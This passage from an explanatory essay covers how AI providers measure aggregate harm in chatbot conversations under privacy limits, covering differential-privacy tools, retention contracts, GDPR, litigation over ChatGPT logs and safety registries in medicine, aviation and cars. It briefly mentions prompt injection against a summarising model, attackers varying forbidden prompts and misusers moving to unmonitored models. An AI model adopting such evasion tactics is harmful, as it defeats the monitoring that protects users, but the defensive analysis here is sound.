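The definition of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one conversation, frequent users get weaker protection because the privacy losses from their conversations add up. For someone with 30 conversations in a dataset, ε = 0.1 per conversation becomes ε = 3 for all of them together, which allows their conversations to make a result about 20 times as likely.

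Protecting a whole person requires a limit on how much each person can contribute. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) adds up each user's contributions and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed maximum. The noise must then be large enough to hide that maximum, so if each user can contribute up to ten conversations to a count, the noise must be ten times as large as it would be for one conversation. A lower maximum needs less noise but discards more of what heavy users did. With a maximum of ten, someone whose delusion deepened over 200 conversations would count as ten at most, yet these may be the people researchers studying harm most need to count in full. A person with several accounts would usually count as several people.

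### Summaries written from keywords

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, is a version of Clio's method with a differential-privacy guarantee. It finds cluster centres with a private form of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters that then appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five relevant keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. An instruction planted in a conversation could still fool the model that picks the keywords, but each conversation can contribute at most five.

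Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. Without noise, Urania recovered 91% of the topics that the copy found. With a total ε of about 17, which is a very weak privacy guarantee, it recovered 72%. With ε at about 5, it recovered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed 11% of the clusters but more than a third of the topic coverage, so some kinds of conversation probably disappear before others, though this evaluation can't show which.

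A language model that compared the two sets of summaries chose Urania's as the better ones in 62% to 70% of cases. But both sets scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise often put an unrelated disease into the description. At ε = 50, all of the attacker's confident answers were still correct when Urania ran on Qwen. Annamalai and colleagues chose these high values of ε for comparison with Clio and consider them inadequate for real use.

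Google has since applied Urania to its own chatbot, Gemini. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images, without looking at any image or individual prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, a far stricter privacy limit than any in the original tests.

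Random sampling probably accounts for much of that. An analysis with ε = 3 that covers a random one in 400 conversations has an ε of about 0.05 for the whole population, because most people's conversations aren't in it. But that sample would include only two or three of the fictional model's 1,000 daily harms. The Gemini study also excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

### Secure hardware

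Urania's proof holds only if Google runs the software as described and doesn't look at the conversations during processing. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that lets outsiders check this. It uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove to another computer exactly which program they are running.

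A user's device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it, along with the required ε and δ. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A language model sorts each upload into categories inside the protected hardware, and the system adds noise to the totals before anything leaves it. The policies and the key service's code appear in a public log, and anyone can trace them to the source code. Google uses the system in production, for example to learn what topics people record in its Recorder app.

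Outsiders can therefore confirm that Google never sees the individual records, with some exceptions. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted message or the time it takes to process, and it assumes that the chip's manufacturer isn't helping Google. It also protects each upload rather than each person.

For safety work, the larger gap is that the policy doesn't specify the question the model answers about each record, so an outsider can verify that a published count protects privacy but can't tell from the policy whether the model was given the right question. The policy also limits how many times an analysis can use each upload. An analyst who saw a worrying count couldn't open the conversations behind it, whereas Anthropic's safety staff can.

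Protected hardware lets the system add noise once, after pooling the data. Cheu and colleagues note that results are less accurate when each device adds its own noise before uploading, and the same would be true of deployers. If the fictional model's 5,000 deployers each added noise at ε = 0.1 to their daily count of harms, the combined error would have a standard deviation of about 1,000, which is as large as the true total.

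### The successors of late 2026

Two newer methods are less open-ended than Clio but answer specific questions better. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions an analyst wants to answer. A model works out which attributes of a conversation are relevant and creates up to three levels of categories for each. The method then publishes an artificial table whose statistics resemble those of the real data, and analysts can query it as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

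They tested the methods by asking factual questions about WildChat and scoring the replies against reference answers that needed no privacy protection. At ε = 1, SHIP got 63% right. A method modelled on Cheu and colleagues' approach got 45%, and Urania got 6%, partly because its keyword summaries weren't designed for detailed questions. SHIP did no better, at 59%, when the privacy guarantee was loosened to ε = 10, so noise evidently wasn't its main source of error. The reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have favoured it.

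To deal with small categories, SHIP has a model suggest ones that the threshold has probably removed. This helps with predictable harms, though their counts remain noisy. The method did poorly at recovering the order in which conversations moved between several topics. It reported too many short sequences and lost the long ones, which makes it less useful for studying harms that develop gradually over a conversation.

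Razeghi's method uses a list of concepts fixed before any data is analysed and publishes a noisy total for each. A model writes the report from these totals, and a program checks that every figure and comparison in it matches them. Because the concepts stay the same, an analyst can compare one month with the next, whereas Clio and Urania form new clusters each time. However, the method finds nothing outside the list. Razeghi evaluated it on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, so its performance on chatbot conversations is unknown.

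| Method | Guarantee | What the analyst sees | Suitability for rare harms | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, research runs | None proved | Descriptions and sizes of large clusters | Poor, because it drops small clusters | Whether published clusters identify anyone, but not whether they are accurate |
| Clio, safety runs | None, apart from limits on staff access | Clusters of any size, linked accounts and flagged conversations | Better, but it still needs a repeated pattern | Almost nothing |
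| Urania | Differential privacy for each conversation | Descriptions written from common keywords | Poor | The proof, but not that the provider followed the method |
| Secure hardware | Differential privacy for each upload | Noisy totals by category | Poor for small counts, with no way to follow up | How the system processed the data, but not whether the question was sensible |
| SHIP | Differential privacy for each record | An artificial table | Fair for harms that a model can predict | The proof, but not that the provider followed the method |
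| Razeghi's fixed concepts | Differential privacy for each record or each user | Noisy totals for concepts on a list | Fair for listed harms with enough cases | The proof, and that the report matches the totals |

Clio's safety runs are the best of these for finding rare and severe harms, but the hardest for an outsider to check. A provider can reasonably use unprotected analysis internally and publish only privacy-protected totals. But readers of a safety case that relied on the internal analysis would have to trust evidence they can't examine.

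### Who chooses the questions

A provider that guarantees privacy still chooses what to study and what to publish. The Gemini image study covered social trends, marketing, education, product pictures and architecture. For the social category, the researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they had already seen in the press, on social media or in blog posts. None of the five categories concerned misuse, such as sexual images of real people. That is a legitimate choice for a study of how people use a product, but it means the study can't show that misuse is uncommon.

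Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups design studies using Clio: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that might help people break its rules. The groups were free to publish unflattering results.

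The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic also released the clusters that the groups received. It had removed or edited fewer than 5% of them in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards.

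The pilot gave the groups a say in the questions, but they couldn't check the answers. They had to test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them. Anthropic also chose the groups, all of which it already knew. The studies left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through another company's application.

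## What providers cannot see, and what law and contracts stop them from pooling

The business conversations missing from Anthropic's studies are only part of what a model provider can't examine. Coverage, the share of a model's total use that an observer can examine, also depends on where the model runs, what contracts allow and how people divide their use between companies.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the developer knowing how many are in use. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang point out in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that many such models run on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody may be monitoring them directly. They add that a hosting service that runs an open model for its customers can monitor usage much as an application developer can. That monitoring doesn't cover copies that people run on their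 own machines.

Providers of closed models also can't see some of the use, because many businesses reach the models through a cloud host. Microsoft tells customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, however, Anthropic runs the Claude models in the same Microsoft catalogue on its own infrastructure and processes the conversations itself.

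Someone who confides in one company's chatbot at home and another's at work looks like a moderate user to both companies, even if their total use is heavy. A company whose model answers a question about chest pain also seldom learns whether the person saw a doctor.

### Retention terms in late 2026

Some business customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering. The table shows what the main companies kept in autumn 2026, according to terms published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and to two AWS pages, *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models through Bedrock. Fable and Mythos are Anthropic's strongest models.

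| Route to the model | Conversations the company keeps | What reaches the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | All, for up to 30 days | Everything |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Limited safety signals |
| Anthropic's API, Fable and Mythos | All, for at least 30 days | Everything, though staff can normally read only flagged conversations |
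| Fable on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | No content, because AWS does the reviewing |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged ones, for up to 30 days | No content |
| Fable, Mythos and recent GPT models on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Some access for automated checks |
| Google's own models on Google Cloud, standard terms | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google is the developer |
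| OpenAI's models on Azure | Samples of suspicious traffic | No content |

Most of these terms have exceptions. Google doesn't log prompts to most of its own models when the customer has a negotiated master agreement, so some of its largest customers may be among the least visible. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for a particular model by giving written notice. It may then either keep conversations in encrypted form, which its staff can't read unless the law requires them to, or keep and read the conversations that its classifiers flag.

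Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026 and did not change the terms for older models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Recognising the attack requires comparing the attempts.

Many customers disliked the rule. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic store their conversations for 30 days, with human review, whereas data from earlier models had stayed inside AWS. The security analysts at Securosis objected that this reduced Bedrock to Anthropic's own service with fewer features. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private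 questions. By November, AWS was keeping the data and reviewing it itself, so Anthropic could not see Bedrock conversations.

The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Google tells customers they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them the stored data stays with Google. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data where it is stored.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now building systems that look for patterns in conversations without showing the conversations to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related conversations, which the customer stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends alerts to the customer, whose staff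 investigate. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until the end of December 2026.

These systems should help a bank notice that a thief is using its account. They may do less about misuse spread across many customers, because neither announcement explains how the company would compare conversations that different customers store separately.

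Limits on how hosts may use stored data also make aggregate harm harder to measure. Google keeps conversations with other companies' strongest models solely to monitor for abuse, and AWS keeps them to detect abuse. Neither slightly bad medical advice nor a political lean in the model's answers is abuse by the customer, so these terms appear to bar a host from using even a complete month of records to count either one. A month is also too short to follow someone's growing dependence on a chatbot.

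Under zero data retention, the provider still processes each conversation, so it can count requests and run classifiers on them as they arrive. If the contract allowed it, the provider could also count a harm it had defined in advance. But it couldn't later search past conversations to answer a new question, reread them to find the classifier's mistakes, or connect one conversation with another.

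### What 60% coverage can establish

Suppose a provider can examine 60% of a model's use and finds harm in 0.1% of those conversations. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two parts:

overall rate = (0.6 × rate in the seen part) + (0.4 × rate in the unseen part)

The seen part contributes 0.06 percentage points. The unseen part could contribute anywhere from 0 points, if none of its conversations are harmful, to 40 points, if they all are. The overall rate is therefore between 0.06% and 40.06%.

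The upper limit counts every unseen conversation as harmful. That is implausible, but ruling it out takes an assumption or more evidence. Higher coverage alone helps little. A provider that saw 99% of use and found harm in 0.1% of it would still have an upper limit of 1.1%, 11 times the observed rate. It would need to see 99.9% of use to bring the limit down to twice that rate.

| What the provider knows or assumes about the unseen 40% | Overall rate |
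|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06% to 40.06% |
| Harm is at most ten times as common as in the seen part | 0.06% to 0.46% |
| Harm is no more common than in the seen part | 0.06% to 0.1% |
| Harm is equally common | 0.1% |
| A random sample of 10,000 unseen conversations contains no harm | 0.06% to about 0.07%, with 95% confidence |

The last row requires no assumption about how the two parts compare. If a random sample of 10,000 conversations from the unseen part contains no harmful ones, the true rate there is probably below 0.03%, which adds at most 0.012 points to the total. A small random sample of the unseen part is therefore more useful than a large increase in coverage. A cloud host or a customer with its own logs could draw such a sample. Nobody could draw one from copies on private machines, because no list of those conversations exists. The number of those conversations is also unknown,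 so a provider whose model anyone can download can't be sure that its coverage is 60%.

A provider that can't sample the unseen part might still know what people use it for, and could adjust its estimate of the overall harm rate to match. Suppose a tenth of the seen conversations are about relationships, with a harm rate of 0.8%, and the rest have a rate of 0.022%, for an average of 0.1%. The overall rate is then about 0.07% if the unseen part has no relationship conversations, and about 0.22% if they make up half of it. This adjustment assumes that relationship conversations are equally risky in both parts, which might not hold if the unseen ones take place in a coaching application with different instructions.

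### When misusers choose the unseen part

Deliberate misuse breaks these assumptions most easily, because people who expect monitoring can go elsewhere. Suppose that all harm in the fictional model's 100 million daily conversations is misuse, and that it occurs at the same rate, 0.1%, in the seen and unseen parts. That makes 60,000 cases a day in the seen part and 40,000 in the unseen part. The provider then improves its monitoring, and three-quarters of the misuse in the seen part moves to the unseen part. The observed rate falls to 0.025%. A provider that assumed equal rates would report that total misuse had dropped from 100,000 cases a day to 25,000, although the total hadn't changed.

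Something like this already happens. When ChatGPT refused to help with the covert campaign against Japan's prime minister described earlier, the campaign's operators went ahead using other models, some of which they ran on their own machines.

Misuse may be rarer in traffic covered by zero data retention than in traffic the provider can see, except when someone steals a customer's credentials. Zero data retention usually requires the provider's approval, and the organisations that want it include banks and hospitals, which are less likely than an anonymous account to be running a scam. But a mistake in a hospital may do more damage than one in an ordinary chat, so a provider shouldn't assume that accidental harm is also rarer in this traffic.

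### European data-protection law

Even when a provider can reach the data, the law may restrict how it uses them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a hospital builds an application on someone else's model, the hospital is normally the controller and the model provider is its processor. If the provider decided on its own to count medical errors across all its hospital customers, it would become a controller for that work and need its own legal basis. For a consumer chatbot, the provider is already the controller, which may be one reason published studies concentrate on consumer use.

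Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller also can't collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards, such as removing names, but the controller can't use statistical results to make decisions about a particular person. Counting harmful conversations could therefore qualify as statistics, but not tracing them to an account and banning it. Anthropic's research and safety runs of Clio differ in much the same way.

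The usual legal basis for monitoring without consent is legitimate interest. The controller needs a lawful interest, such as preventing fraud. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Privacy-preserving analysis makes the last condition easier to satisfy, but it can make reading individual conversations harder to justify, because reading them isn't necessary if aggregate summaries would answer the question.

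Legitimate interest isn't enough for special-category data, which include information about health, political opinions, religion and sex life. The GDPR prohibits processing these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Conversations about suicide, delusions and elections contain a lot of this data, so the harms that researchers most want to count are among the hardest to study lawfully. The exception for research and statistics needs a basis in EU or national law, so what a company may do can differ between countries. The GDPR's preamble describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work, but a provider might still struggle to show that routine monitoring of its own product qualifies.

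The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information from which no one could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A daily total of 1,000 harmful conversations is clearly anonymous. A description of a small cluster might not be, because Annamalai and colleagues extracted individuals' diseases from such descriptions. Differential privacy can help to show that a published figure is anonymous. But a provider still has to process personal data to produce the figure, and it needs a legal basis for that processing however harmless the result.

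### The unfinished digital omnibus

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would treat information as personal data only for an organisation that could itself identify the person. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that this change was meant to reflect recent court rulings, but the EU's data-protection authorities thought it narrowed the definition further than the courts had.

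The proposal could have made pooling much easier. If a provider had replaced every name in its conversations with a code and sent the conversations to a university that could not reverse the codes, the university might not have been handling personal data under the Commission's definition, though the provider still would have been.

The authorities rejected the definition outright in an opinion adopted on 10 February 2026, according to Lexgo. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stop being personal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, soon dropped the new definitions of personal data and scientific research from its draft. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-liberties groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

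By May, the Council's text had also dropped a legitimate-interest basis for AI processing, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The omnibus's separate changes to AI law reached a provisional agreement that month. On 21 October, the Council adopted a position on the GDPR that keeps the current definition of personal data but makes AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position also adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

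The omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR's rules on usage data, because the Council and the European Parliament still have to negotiate. Making it easier to train models would not necessarily help anyone measure harm. If the final text covers only model development, a provider could find it simpler to train on people's conversations than to study how those conversations affected them.

### Trade secrets and competition law

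Business conversations often contain other people's secrets. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A deployer's instructions to the model may also be trade secrets, which EU law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A deployer could lose that protection by letting its provider pool the instructions with other companies' data. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the Council's October position would strengthen the protection of trade secrets in EU data rules.

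Competition law limits what rival providers can tell each other. EU and American law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and an exchange of commercially sensitive information can count as such an agreement. Combining the harm rates of several providers requires knowing how many conversations each one handles. If those counts were broken down by subject, each provider could see where its rivals' business was growing.

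An independent body could collect the figures and publish only the total, but the total can reveal too much when few companies contribute. If two providers contribute, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With three, each learns the sum of the other two. Older and less detailed figures are safer to share but less useful for spotting a new fault. The Frontier Model Forum's request for clearer antitrust guidance shows that the companies are unsure what the law allows them to share, even about threats. Researchers could instead run queries on data that stay with each company, but the companies would still have to agree on which results to release.

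### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Providers also have to consider who else might demand the data they store. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI told API customers with zero data retention that the order didn't affect them, because there was nothing to preserve. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

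The newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute narrowed to 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI selected at random. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded API customers and ChatGPT's business and education customers. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this. She found the whole sample relevant and thought that removing identifying details, along with other safeguards, protected users well enough, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

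Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). Like her, he rejected OpenAI's privacy argument (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI complied, under controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying irrelevant material. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*).

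The random sample is useful beyond the copyright case because it can show how common something is. A search for the newspaper's name would have found examples of copying but not how often it happened. In 20 million random conversations, something that happens once in every 100,000 should appear about 200 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 14%. The sample is also 80 times the size of each study that Anthropic let outside groups design, and those groups couldn't read Claude's conversations. The plaintiffs now have a better view of ordinary ChatGPT use than most safety researchers, but they may use the logs only for their case, not to study suicide or political persuasion.

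The court case gives a provider a reason to delete data that it might need for a safety case. If a provider keeps conversations for safety, a court may order it to disclose them to people its users never expected would read them. But without those conversations, the provider can't investigate a harm that comes to light a year later.

### Privacy advocates and safety researchers

Privacy advocates distrust AI companies' claims to need more data. In October the Austrian campaign group noyb accused EU governments of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. Its complaint concerned training, but similar objections apply to safety monitoring. Examining every conversation for signs of danger means treating every user as a suspect. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations,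 even though it was meant to fight serious crime. Those records didn't include what people said, whereas chatbot logs do.

At the fictional model's scale, even an accurate detector would send thousands of innocent conversations a day to reviewers. Someone with suicidal thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it could report them, and that loss wouldn't appear in any count of harmful conversations.

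Researchers who want wider access reply that providers already hold much of this data because they store consumer conversations. Keeping outsiders away therefore protects users from those outsiders but not from the company, and nobody else can check the company's account of the harm. For this reason, Stein and colleagues want governments to link usage data with incident records. People harmed by a model also have an interest in someone discovering the harm.

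Some engineers think better technology can satisfy both sides. Tetali, who works on such systems at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and protected hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The paper also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because OpenAI can't see the content behind an alert in its new system, so a customer who contests a decision may have to hand over the conversations the system was built to protect.

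The amount of privacy people would have to give up depends on the type of harm. To estimate how often a visible harm occurs, a researcher might need 10,000 of the fictional model's 40 million unseen daily conversations, or one in 4,000, and wouldn't need to know who wrote them. Finding coordinated misuse requires nearly all the traffic, with account details attached. A law that let an independent body draw small random samples, for statistics only, would therefore be much easier to defend than general monitoring, but it would do almost nothing against dispersed misuse.

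## Public registries and fleet-wide safety data

Even a perfect random sample of conversations would show only what people typed and what the model answered, not what happened to those people afterwards. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars can start with the people who were hurt. But each doctor, airline or manufacturer sees too few cases to recognise a pattern, so regulators look for patterns using registers of what is in use, incident reports, and networks that run the same query on many organisations' records.

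The simplest tool is a register, where a supplier lists its name, the product and the product's purpose, and updates the entry when something changes. Once someone discovers a fault, an authority can use the register to find out whom to warn, though the register doesn't detect harm itself. Carmakers recall cars this way, by matching a defective part to the identification numbers of the cars that contain it, and then to the owners.

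### Reports of side effects

Incident reports can expose a hazard that nobody was looking for. Doctors, patients and drug companies send accounts of suspected side effects to national databases, where analysts look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe several ways of measuring this. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio:

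PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs in the database.

Suppose a database has 400 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 of which mention it. Liver injury accounts for 5% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the rest, so the ratio is 5. A common rule is to follow up when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention the injury with that drug, and the chi-squared statistic, which is used to check whether the difference could be due to chance, is at least 4. In this example the statistic is about 60.

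A ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. If the company changed a coating that caused nausea, and 200 reports of nausea disappeared, the ratio would double to 10 with no more liver injuries than before. The database also has no count of the people who took the drug without trouble. The ratio is 5 whether 1,000 people took the drug or 10 million, though 20 reports would be alarming in the first case and much less so in the second.

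The true number of injuries is probably much larger than 20. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects found by intensive searching with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of side effects had not been reported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would imply between about 110 and 1,000 cases.

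Publicity makes reporting uneven as well as incomplete. After the statin cerivastatin left the market, reports of muscle damage from other statins increased. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that lawsuits and social media can drive up reports, and that a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. AI companies attract plenty of lawsuits and publicity, so a rise in reports about a chatbot might be due only to news coverage.

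Reports work best for conditions that are rare and often caused by drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Someone who has a heart attack is less likely to suspect a drug, and for such common events Cutroneo and colleagues recommend healthcare databases instead. Many of the harms that people attribute to AI, such as suicidal thoughts, following bad advice and changes in political opinion, are also common and occurred long before chatbots existed.

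The ratio could also miss a fault in a shared model. If analysts compared applications that all used the model, the fault would raise the share of reports about the harm it caused in every application, and every ratio would stay close to 1. Analysts would have to compare models instead, but for that they'd need to know which model each report concerned, and the person making the report seldom knows. Even a comparison between models would miss an update that doubled every kind of harm, because a and b would both double and the ratio would stay the same.

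### Sending the question to the data

The Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor medicines, provides the missing count of users. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format, so Sentinel's operations centre can send them all the same program. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns summary results, which the centre combines. The records stay behind each organisation's firewall, and the FDA has no direct access to them.

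*Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel System* (Michnick, 2026) reports that the network had more than 540 million patient identifiers by October 2025, of which about 139 million were still accumulating data. The total is larger than the population of the United States, presumably because people who change insurers get a new identifier.

The FDA leads and funds the Sentinel System under a law Congress passed in 2007. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) explains that the law also gives the agency a reason to use Sentinel. Before the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk of an approved drug, it must find that side-effect reports and Sentinel's main analysis system can't answer the question. The results of all analyses by the main system are public.

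One of Sentinel's early successes concerned a bowel obstruction called intussusception. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, had caused about 1 to 1.5 extra cases per 10,000 babies vaccinated. Yih (2013) recounts in *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination* that the makers of two later vaccines tested each in trials of more than 60,000 children and saw no increase. Studies in other countries then suggested an increase, and in 2010 the FDA began its own study using Sentinel's pilot version.

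*Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used three health plans' records of 507,874 first doses of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq. The main analysis compared the period just after vaccination with another period for the same babies, so lasting differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated children couldn't distort the result. It found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2), or about eight among half a million babies. At that rate, fewer than one extra case would be expected in a trial that gave the vaccine to all 60,000 participants. The FDA added the finding to RotaTeq's label.

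Here Sentinel measured a risk that people already suspected. The FDA has since also used it to search for risks without starting from a particular suspicion. By the end of 2024, two of those searches had produced statistically significant alerts, and the agency closed both after a preliminary review. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that from 2022 to 2024 the system contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and that after 17 studies the FDA decided it didn't need to act. The center also reports that insurance claims lack the clinical detail needed to answer some questions.

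A more basic obstacle to copying Sentinel for AI is that usually nothing connects a model provider's record of a conversation to a hospital's record of what happened to the patient. Sentinel uses insurers' records, which contain both the exposure and the outcome because an insurer pays for both the prescription and the hospital stay.

### Aviation's pooled flight data

Airline crashes are so rare that safety analysts learn mostly from near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. It combines airlines' flight-recorder data and their employees' voluntary safety reports with radar tracks, weather and other public records. The more than 40 participating airlines operate nearly all American commercial airline flights.

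MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data, and a board of government and industry representatives decides what to study. The airlines contribute their data voluntarily, on the understanding that the FAA won't use the pooled data to punish them or their pilots. An airline can compare its own record with the combined figure but can't see a competitor's.

An early study of pooled airline data examined cockpit warnings of high ground around San Francisco Bay. A single airline might have seen only a few of these warnings and blamed its crews. The pooled data showed that crews from different airlines were getting warnings in the same places, which suggested that the shared airspace was the cause, and the FAA changed the procedures for flying there. Investigating a fault in a shared AI model would require the same kind of comparison across applications.

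Airlines contribute data because it is kept secret, but that secrecy also prevents the public from checking the results. Sentinel avoids this compromise because its data partners don't make the products it investigates. In AI, as in aviation, the companies with the best data could be harmed by disclosing it.

### Crash reports from automated cars

Regulators can also make reporting compulsory. Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops driving. The order covers driverless cars and cars with driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. Companies must now report the most serious crashes within five days. They must also report minor collisions involving driverless cars every month, and these reports include many events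 too small to attract attention individually.

The first results, published in 2022, showed how hard such reports are to interpret. Over about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they automatically sent crash data to the company. Some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if the owner complained. NHTSA warned that the reports could be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and that it had not adjusted the totals for the number of cars or the distance driven. The totals therefore couldn't show whether Teslas were more dangerous than other cars.

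A similar order for AI would have the same bias. A provider that searched its conversations carefully would report more harm than one that stored none of its customers' conversations, even if their models were equally safe. Companies may also omit important facts from their reports. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for not disclosing in its reports on one crash that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

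### What governments record about AI

The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must register most of these systems before selling them, and the public will be able to read most entries. But changes to the Act agreed in May 2026 postpone the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database can't yet provide much information.

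Even when it is full, the database will be a poor way to find out which systems share a model. A provider has to describe its system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, but there is no field for the general-purpose model the system uses. Most private companies, unlike public bodies, don't have to register their use of a high-risk system, so the database could list a recruitment tool without showing whether five employers use it or 5,000. Most ordinary chatbots won't appear in it. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own duty to report incidents.

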